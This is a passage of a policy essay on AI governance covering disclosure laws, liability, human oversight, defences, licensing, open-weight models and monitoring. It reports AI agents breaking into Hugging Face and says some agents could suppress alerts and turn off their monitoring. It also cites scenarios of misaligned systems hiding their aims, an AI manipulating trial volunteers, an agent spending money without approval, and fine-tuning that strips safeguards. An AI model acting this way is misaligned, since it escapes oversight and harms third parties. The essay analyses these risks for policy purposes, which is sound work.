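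In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR criticised the method but agreed that the risk was low.

The criticism of the method matters even though METR agreed with the answer, because a poor method can give the right answer about today's models and still fail to detect when a more capable one becomes dangerous. Someone who heard only that METR considered the risk low would not know about this problem.

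A review of one model can go out of date quickly, and companies use some models internally before the public sees them. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) therefore argues for assessing a whole company periodically instead of checking each model when it goes on sale. Periodic assessments would need continuing access, which a developer can currently refuse.

The reviews cover very little about present harms. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page August report sets out three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer with excellent access could have checked every claim about these threats without learning whether Claude treated Black and white jobseekers equally.

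### Do companies become safer when they have to disclose more?

The new laws have changed what companies publish. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But publishing a framework doesn't show that engineers have changed how they build or test models.

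SB 53 may also make companies promise less. It penalises large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, which gives every company the law covers a reason to leave out anything it might not manage. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its voluntary safety policy and had no binding rules on internal use of its models. This is one critic's description, which Mowshowitz included in his account of Calvin's exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

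Voluntary disclosure can reveal more than the law requires. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists episodes from the August report, including one in which agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required an incident report unless someone had been hurt. If legislators punished companies for admitting such things, they might be less frank in the next report, so a reporting law has to protect honest disclosure while still penalising negligence.

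David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026, saying that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's view that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. Mowshowitz adds that anyone determined to get around a rule will find a way. Robinson knew how the reports were written, so his warning deserves weight. The reports are still useful, though, because an outsider can hardly judge a company's culture without knowing what it tested and what it ignored.

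### Information is worth less without the power to act

Even people who helped inspire SB 53 support the objection that disclosure changes little by itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. It cited tobacco companies that misled the public despite the evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted that warning and argued that, without independent verification, the state might enforce the law only against very serious violations.

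SB 53 gives California no power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model or to make it improve a weak framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, after legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that published a poorly supported risk assessment might not be fined at all, because the ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

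Disclosure did lead to action over the Hugging Face break-in, though mostly outside SB 53. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued six weeks later, accusing OpenAI of breaking the state's general law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices.

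OpenAI told CBS News that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The court has not decided whether the company broke the law. The penalties may also be small, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its agents could matter far more.

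Supporters of disclosure reply that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early could make bad policies permanent, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but the approach works only if somebody acts on the evidence. The Hugging Face attack also showed that SB 53 wasn't collecting some of the most useful evidence.

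Disclosure is in some ways better suited to present harms than to catastrophic risks. Discrimination and fraud are already illegal, but victims often can't prove them. If Derek Mobley could see how often Workday's software rejected older or disabled applicants, he could use the figures in a case that a court already has the power to decide. But someone who learned that a new model could help make a bioweapon might find that no official had the power to stop its release. Disclosure would probably achieve more for Mobley, yet SB 53 requires it only for catastrophic risks.

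Newsom's September order could narrow that gap for catastrophic risks. In it, he asked for advice on placing independent auditors inside frontier developers, having them verify risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could check. None of these measures would make an employer disclose how its hiring software treats applicants.

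## Do liability, human oversight and stronger defences help with every kind of risk?

Disclosures can reveal that a company's AI is dangerous, but people still need a way to make the company act, or to limit the damage if it doesn't. Liability makes companies pay for harm they cause. Human oversight lets a person stop a bad decision, and stronger defences protect people from attacks and accidents that nobody prevented.

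### How liability changes a developer's choices

In American law, most claims for accidental injury depend on negligence. According to Keith's *Panel* (2026), a report on a congressional discussion of AI agents, the claimant generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises.

Courts usually judge precautions narrowly. If a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who gives this example in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks courts would treat AI the same way. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing if a criminal got around its model's safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

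Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants them to add frontier AI development to the list, and *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) made a similar case soon after the Hugging Face break-in. But courts rarely add activities to the list. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that they also usually do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object it has already sold.

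Suppose a developer has run the standard tests but knows of a weakness that would take three months to fix. Releasing the model now would earn an extra $30 million, but it would also create a 5% chance that criminals use the weakness to do $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $50 million. Under negligence law the developer would probably pay nothing, so it would make more money by releasing the model now. Under strict liability it would expect to pay $50 million, so it would do better to fix the weakness first.

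Insurance could have the same effect. An insurer might charge $60 million to cover the model as it is and $5 million once the developer has fixed it. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that this works only if courts hold developers liable. Otherwise the insurer would have nothing to pay out and no reason to charge more for the dangerous version. Weil and Arnold also oppose giving companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure, because companies would then have much less reason to take precautions the law didn't list.

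Liability could make companies more careful about bias as well as weapons. The AI Now Institute, whose argument the Center for AI Safety adopted, warned that developers might use a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to customers who can't fix the model. The Workday case raises a similar problem, since the company says employers keep full control of their hiring. If courts held neither the software company nor the employer responsible, neither would have much financial reason to look for bias.

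### Which harms can a court put right?

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) also describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Both victims knew who had caused the loss and how large it was, and the companies could easily afford to pay.

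Other present harms are much harder to take to court. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that election interference rarely causes an injury or property damage that one person can sue over. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover a loss as small as $31. Haykel therefore considers no-fault funds, which compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund could help with small losses, but it would give companies little reason to be careful unless those that caused more harm had to pay more into it.

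A catastrophe can do more harm than the company responsible could ever pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million people. At $5 million per death, the damage would be $5 trillion, so the expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million a year. It would therefore lose money by spending $1 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would save society far more than that.

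A large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts to hear a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that governments should supplement liability with safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt, and they would choose the rules over liability if only one were possible.

### Could courts charge for near misses?

Weil proposes making companies pay when they come close to a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system has deceived people in a way its makers never intended, and a more capable one might do the same on a far larger scale. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages that reflect this larger danger, on top of compensation for the patients.

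The size of those damages would depend on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. In the invented example, if there were 1,000 near misses, a court could charge $5 billion for each one, which the company could afford. The bill would average $5 billion a year, the same as the expected harm, so the $1 billion safeguard would be worth buying. If there were only ten, the court would have to charge $500 billion for each one, and the company would go bankrupt before paying half of that. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare.

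Nobody knows the ratio, and it probably differs between risks. Agents may escape from tests many times before one causes serious harm, but a model might help someone make a bioweapon without any warning beforehand. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, that guideline would usually limit punitive damages to $90 million, even if the company had come close to killing a million people.

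Governments could also make developers buy insurance. Participants in the congressional discussion considered a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made compensation for nuclear accidents easier to obtain but limited what plant operators had to pay. Weil thinks a limit makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes, because a company has no financial reason to avoid losses above the limit. Compulsory insurance also requires someone to estimate the risk. Dattani's *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026) proposed that frontier companies own a shared insurer, which would enforce safety standards and review incidents. Each company would then have a reason to object when a rival behaved recklessly, though companies that all wanted to move fast might agree on weak standards.

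Even perfectly set damages would not solve some problems. Weil notes that no company can earn back the full value of safety research that all its rivals can use, so governments would still have to fund some of it. Damages would also deter government agencies much less than companies, which matters if armies build dangerous systems.

### What California's suit against OpenAI can achieve

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in shows what courts can do when a near miss causes little measurable damage. Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, neither of which depends on one victim's losses, rather than on an ordinary negligence claim. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*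 (2026).

Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). If a court agreed, that might also help private claimants, because defendants are usually not liable in negligence for injuries that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened its safeguards.

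Besides fines, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be a much larger sum. But it would be hard to work out how much of a company's profit came from careless testing. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, which would reduce the danger however much damage the next attack would have done.

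OpenAI also faces lawsuits from at least eight states that say ChatGPT has hurt children and given adults dangerous medical advice (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). State attorneys general are therefore already suing over both kinds of harm.

In September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, as Grande reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, even though it has fought binding state rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But strict liability could discourage people from releasing open-source models, as Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction*. A volunteer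 who shares a model for free earns nothing from it to cover damages if someone else misuses it.

### What Europe's new liability law leaves out

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will extend strict liability to software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026)). The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), so it might help someone whom a chatbot had made seriously ill.

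The directive does much less for other victims. It doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses for its user (ActuIA's *Agents IA*, 2026), and discrimination or loss of privacy alone isn't enough for a claim. Only individuals can sue, which would exclude Hugging Face. Because the law applies to products on the market, it would not cover a model that escaped while its developer was still testing it.

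A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps by making claims based on fault easier to bring. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but formally withdrew it in October 2025. Claimants have to rely on national rules for such cases, as Baker McKenzie explains. Italy has since adopted some of the missing protections. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a September 2026 decree that lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm and victims claim directly from the company's insurer.

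In October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But parts of the act, including its rules on human oversight, are not yet in force.

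### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The Center for AI Safety recommended human oversight because a person could correct a biased decision or switch off a hazardous system before it did harm. Both depend on the person noticing that something is wrong.

The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their output, override it and stop the system. An employer or bank that uses one must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, education, policing and essential services. The duties for standalone software were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. It has also postponed those for AI built into products such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, European data protection law already gives people some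 right to human review of fully automated decisions.

Experiments suggest that having a person review an AI system's output often won't help much. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

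People can also miss a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to flag, although the instruments still showed what was happening. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

Neither experiment tested loan officers, but the results suggest how many mistakes human reviewers might miss. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects 50 applicants. If the bank's reviewers did as well as the most experienced radiologists, they would correct about 23 of the rejections and leave the other 27 in place. If they did only as well as the least experienced radiologists, 40 would remain. A bank could ask its staff to decide before they see the software's answer, but then the software would save much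 less time.

Reviewing one case at a time is also a poor way to find discrimination. Each rejection may look reasonable, and the reviewer would need figures for thousands of applicants to see that the software rejects one group twice as often as another. An audit is better suited to finding such patterns. The reviewer is more useful when an applicant appeals with information the software didn't have, such as an illness that explains a missed payment.

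### Can anyone supervise 700 agents?

A loan decision can usually wait a day, and the bank can reverse it. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. If each had taken one action a minute, they would have taken about 2.5 million actions. At ten seconds per action, checking them all would have taken one person 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

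OpenAI's staff did not catch the attack in time. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that the company took nearly a week to realise its own agents were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

A developer can require human approval only for a few important actions, such as connecting to the internet or spending money. This is much more practical than requiring approval for every action, but it depends on software to recognise the important ones and ask. OpenAI's Operator agent had a safeguard of this kind but still bought eggs without asking for approval.

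Developers also use other AI systems to watch their agents and alert a person when something looks wrong. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint says OpenAI found in October that some agents inside the company could suppress these alerts and turn off the monitoring. A month later, the company published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A person who waits for an alert could therefore miss a problem, much like the students whose aid stayed silent.

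For fast agents, the important decisions come before the agents start: what they can access, which actions will stop them automatically, and whether they can interfere with the monitor. The AI Act's requirement that a person can stop the system is still worth having, but it only helps once someone knows the system should be stopped. A law that simply required "human oversight" could lead both a bank and an AI developer to hire more reviewers, when the developer needed a better-isolated test environment.

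### Defences that pay off without an AI attack

Defences can protect people even when a company has been careless and nobody was watching. Mengesha argues that prevention that works 99% of the time is still unlikely to contain every failure. If 100 independent attacks each had a 1% chance of getting through, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

Many of these defences would also deal with problems that exist without AI. *AI Could Break Things* gives the example of caller ID, which phone companies could make much harder to fake but have been slow to fix. Fixing it would help protect a pensioner from a caller with a cloned voice, and from an ordinary fraudster. For biased decisions, the essay recommends more openness and a quick way to appeal, which would help people whether software or an official made the mistake.

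Software security has a similar advantage, because a company that repairs a flaw protects itself from criminals, foreign spies and escaped AI agents at once. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects security to favour defenders eventually, because developers will be able to use AI to find flaws before they release a program. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. His argument also applies better to new software than to a hospital's 15-year-old equipment, which may have no one left to repair it.

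Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse to supply a customer who has no good reason to want one. This could stop someone from making a virus whether they learned how from a textbook or a chatbot. But criminals might use AI to disguise their orders. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software had missed many AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Screening still achieves little if customers can order from a company that doesn't do it.

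A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Developers already have commercial reasons to protect the weights. Some of the controls against theft could also stop an AI system from copying itself to another computer. For example, if the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and the network let out only one gigabyte a day, copying them would take almost three years. Such controls are useful against theft and loss of control, but they would not help someone the model had treated unfairly.

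### How much could cleaner air do?

Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill viruses in indoor air, whether the virus came from nature or a laboratory. Buterin guesses that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, faster testing by a further factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by another factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would reduce it by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20.

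When nobody is immune, one person with seasonal flu infects about 1.3 others, and an outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1. A fifth of Buterin's improvement in air quality would nearly be enough to achieve this, and halving the spread would be more than enough. Measles is much harder to stop because one person infects about 12 to 18 others. Buterin says his full set of measures would stop it too, which is true only if their effect is near the top of his range. A tenfold cut would still leave each person infecting 1.2 to 1.8 others. His figures are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly every building and person would take part.

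Cleaner air could be a no-regret policy, depending on its cost. If a hypothetical national programme cost $10 billion a year and prevented $12 billion a year in medical bills and lost work from ordinary flu and colds, it would be worth having even if nobody ever used AI to make a virus. If it prevented only $8 billion, the other $2 billion would be insurance against a pandemic. To justify that $2 billion, the programme would have to lower the yearly chance of a $5 trillion pandemic by at least 0.04 percentage points.

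In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly for resilience. They recommend strengthening institutions such as the free press, improving governments' technical abilities, and building early warning systems and defences against known AI risks. They call all three "no regret" policies. The label fits early warning of new diseases well, but each defence still has to be worth its cost.

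Someone also has to pay for stronger defences, and each organisation has a reason to leave the work to others. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) suggests a partial remedy, making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its network. But like an AI developer, it couldn't pay for more damage than it was worth.

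OpenAI also supports resilience, which its chief executive and chief scientist have compared to making driving safer with better roads and seat belt laws. That comparison is a weak reason not to regulate AI developers, because governments also made manufacturers build safer cars.

### Would defences hold against a stronger AI?

Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligent system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If one AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings. The defences needn't be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter a system that already had a lot to lose.

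He says this depends on three conditions: that the leading AI doesn't control everyone's physical security, can't disable all their defences by hacking, and can't persuade people they don't need to defend themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks those conditions would probably fail. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that by then the most capable systems might all be misaligned and working together. People would be relying on these systems to design the air filters and vaccines, and the systems could quietly leave out whatever would have stopped them. An aligned system six months behind might not think of every attack in time.

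Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, was less pessimistic. He thought building factories and machines would take years, so a six-month lead might not decide much. A company could also ask human experts for their 50 best ideas for defences and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI kept missing good ideas, its developers would have evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that this evidence would convince enough people to act, since an AI hiding its aims could fund many impressive projects that didn't threaten its plans.

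Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders will have a trustworthy AI nearly as good as the attacker's. If they do, Buterin's defences could prevent many deaths. If they don't, someone would have to stop the dangerous system before it became that powerful, and Buterin also supports slowing the development of superintelligent AI. The case for cleaner air against flu and better security against criminals is the same either way.

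Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defences would be more likely to work if superintelligence took longer to arrive. A country could update its most important software within months, but replacing the ventilation in every school, office and hospital would probably take many years. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, much of that work would be unfinished when people needed it.

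## When does reducing one AI risk make another worse?

A policy that reduces one AI risk can increase another. If a government lets only three companies train the most capable models, there will be fewer reckless developers, which may reduce both cyberattacks and racing, but those three companies will become very powerful.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that efforts to reduce one catastrophic AI risk often make another worse, but rarely conflict with efforts to reduce present harms. For example, people who fear that one company or government will control AI may want powerful models to be widely available, which gives more people the chance to misuse them or lose control of them. He thinks measures that reduce present harms usually reduce existential risk too, or don't affect it. The exceptions he gives include competition for the same money, and quick fixes that work on today's systems but would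 fail on more capable ones.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, give lawmakers seven things to consider, which also help in finding conflicts:

- whether to prevent a harm or respond once it has happened;
- whether to strengthen defenders or weaken attackers;
- how the policy would affect the concentration of power;
- how early in the supply chain to act, since rules on chips or cloud computing are blunter than rules on particular uses;
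- whether anyone could enforce the policy;
- who could prevent the harm most cheaply;
- whether regulation is the right tool at all.

Policies that reduce one AI risk often make another worse. Encouraging developers to release their models openly could spread power more widely, but it would make attackers harder to stop and rules harder to enforce. Stopping attackers in advance usually means denying them some abilities, which requires giving someone the power to decide who gets those abilities.

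### Who would control a licensing system?

Some researchers want developers to get a government licence before they train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Cloud companies, which rent out much of that power, would have to refuse any large training run that lacked a licence. *Mapping AI Policy* compares this to licensing in the aerospace and nuclear industries. A licensing office could refuse a licence to a developer with poor security, which would reduce misuse. It could also require every company to complete the same tests, so that none got ahead by skipping them.

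Licensing would probably favour the largest companies. If complying cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Some start-ups would give up, and the remaining companies would have more influence over the officials regulating them. The officials would gain power too. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a government able to cut off computing power could use that ability against companies the governing party disliked, or to win concessions unrelated to safety.

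The United States government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could get an AI model withdrawn. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no practical way to block users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone.

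The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant only that Anthropic had fixed a security problem, but a licensing law that used such a phrase would let officials demand almost anything. The order was an export control, not a licence, and it doesn't prove that anyone abused their power. Officials may have had a good reason that they couldn't publish, but people outside the government had no way to tell.

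The Delphi experts ranked concentration of power among the most serious AI risks. Saeri and colleagues cite one reason it may be hard to reverse. Power is spread out today partly because governments and companies need people to work, buy things and vote. If AI did most of the work, a strike would do little to restrain whoever controlled the AI.

Supporters of licensing can reply that five companies are easier to watch than fifty, and that fifty rivals may take less care. But with more developers, one may notice a fault that another has missed. Licensing might also do little to concentrate the industry further. If only five companies can afford a frontier training run, a rule that covers only those runs excludes almost nobody, though it would exclude many more if training became cheaper and the threshold stayed the same. The power of officials is easier to limit, because a law could require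 written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal to a court.

### What happens after a developer publishes a model's weights?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, led to a public dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

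Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter on 24 July against early restrictions on open-weight models, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They admitted that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them. But they argued that open models prevent a small group from controlling AI and let many more people look for faults. They also pointed out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

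The attack on Hugging Face that month supports part of their argument. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models, whose safeguards the company had switched off for a test, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). OpenAI's control of the models didn't prevent the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to respond using leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They ran it on their own computers, so none of the attack data left the company.

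The same freedom helps criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Criminals can fine-tune an open model, which means training it a little further, until it stops refusing dangerous requests. One skilled team could do this and share the result with thousands of people who couldn't have done it themselves. Criminals may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

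Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but this doesn't yet work well. Researchers defeated leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Companies also have little incentive to develop stronger safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so governments may have to pay for the research.

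Open-weight models are already common in some forms of misuse, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) noted in February that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse. This is weak evidence that open weights are safe, because models keep improving and developers can't see how people use their copies. The benefit to defenders is better documented, because one company experienced it during a real attack, but one case doesn't show that defenders usually gain more than attackers.

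Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that they always will. In a statement Anthropic published, he said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending people against it would take years. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have money at stake, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open ones.

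Releasing a model in stages can reduce the danger. Z.AI, whose staff helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3. It then widened access while keeping the weights private, and published them only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company could have stopped at either earlier stage, before publishing the weights made the release irreversible.

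Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each new model with what people can already get, and add that small increases in risk can build up. If each release raised the chance of a particular attack by a tenth, seven releases would nearly double it, even though no single release would look alarming.

### When do safeguards stop the defenders?

To investigate the break-in, Hugging Face's staff had to submit real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Safeguards that hinder attackers can therefore also slow down the people trying to stop them. Hugging Face still wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

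The June order was meant to protect American security, but it caused a similar problem on a larger scale. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a letter from nearly 150 security leaders asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). One day after Anthropic switched its models off, its Chinese competitor Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 and used the order to argue that people couldn't rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

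How much a restriction harms defenders depends on how quickly they could use the restricted ability. An engineer who finds a software flaw with AI can sometimes repair it within days, so losing access to the model leaves more flaws unrepaired. In biology, defenders usually need much longer to turn knowledge into a usable vaccine. Restricting help with dangerous viruses may therefore favour defenders overall, even though it would slow some vaccine research. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, but accept that limiting who has nuclear weapons is the only workable approach because there is no good defence against them.

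Developers can also give approved defenders more access than everyone else. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions two such programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These could solve most of the problem for a large security firm. A small hospital would benefit only if it had applied before it was attacked, and somebody would have to check every applicant's identity.

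### How much privacy does monitoring cost?

A developer could instead leave a model available to everyone and watch for misuse. One question about a virus probably comes from a student, but a series of questions about growing it, buying equipment secretly and avoiding the police would be much more worrying. The developer has to store conversations and link those from the same person to notice such a series.

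In 2021, US President Donald Trump issued an order meant to make cloud companies identify their customers. Joe Biden extended the plan in 2023 so that providers would report foreign customers who used large amounts of computing power. Trump repealed Biden's order in 2025, but his administration's June 2026 order may still lead to more identity checks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

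Monitoring affects far more innocent people than criminals. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. A monitor that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each attacker. If employees read the flagged conversations, they would see what many of those people had told the chatbot about their health or their marriage.

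A government might also want the stored conversations for other purposes. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook to build a facial recognition service, and by 2023 American police had used it for nearly a million searches. Most people who posted those photographs presumably did not expect the police to search them.

Checking people closer to the point of harm can protect more of their privacy. If a company that makes DNA to order screened 100,000 customers with the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them, and it wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations. This doesn't work for cyberattacks, which require no special purchase. For those, users would still lose some privacy, but a developer could limit the loss by having software do the first check, deleting unflagged conversations after a few weeks and letting the police see a user's name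 only with a court order.

### Are the hard conflicts mostly among catastrophic risks?

Mowshowitz's claim fits some of these policies much better than others.

| Policy | Conflict among catastrophic risks | Effect on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Less misuse and racing, but more concentrated power | Customers may pay more because there are fewer competitors |
| Restricting open weights | Less misuse, but more concentrated power | Fewer unlabelled deepfakes, but fewer ways to keep data private |
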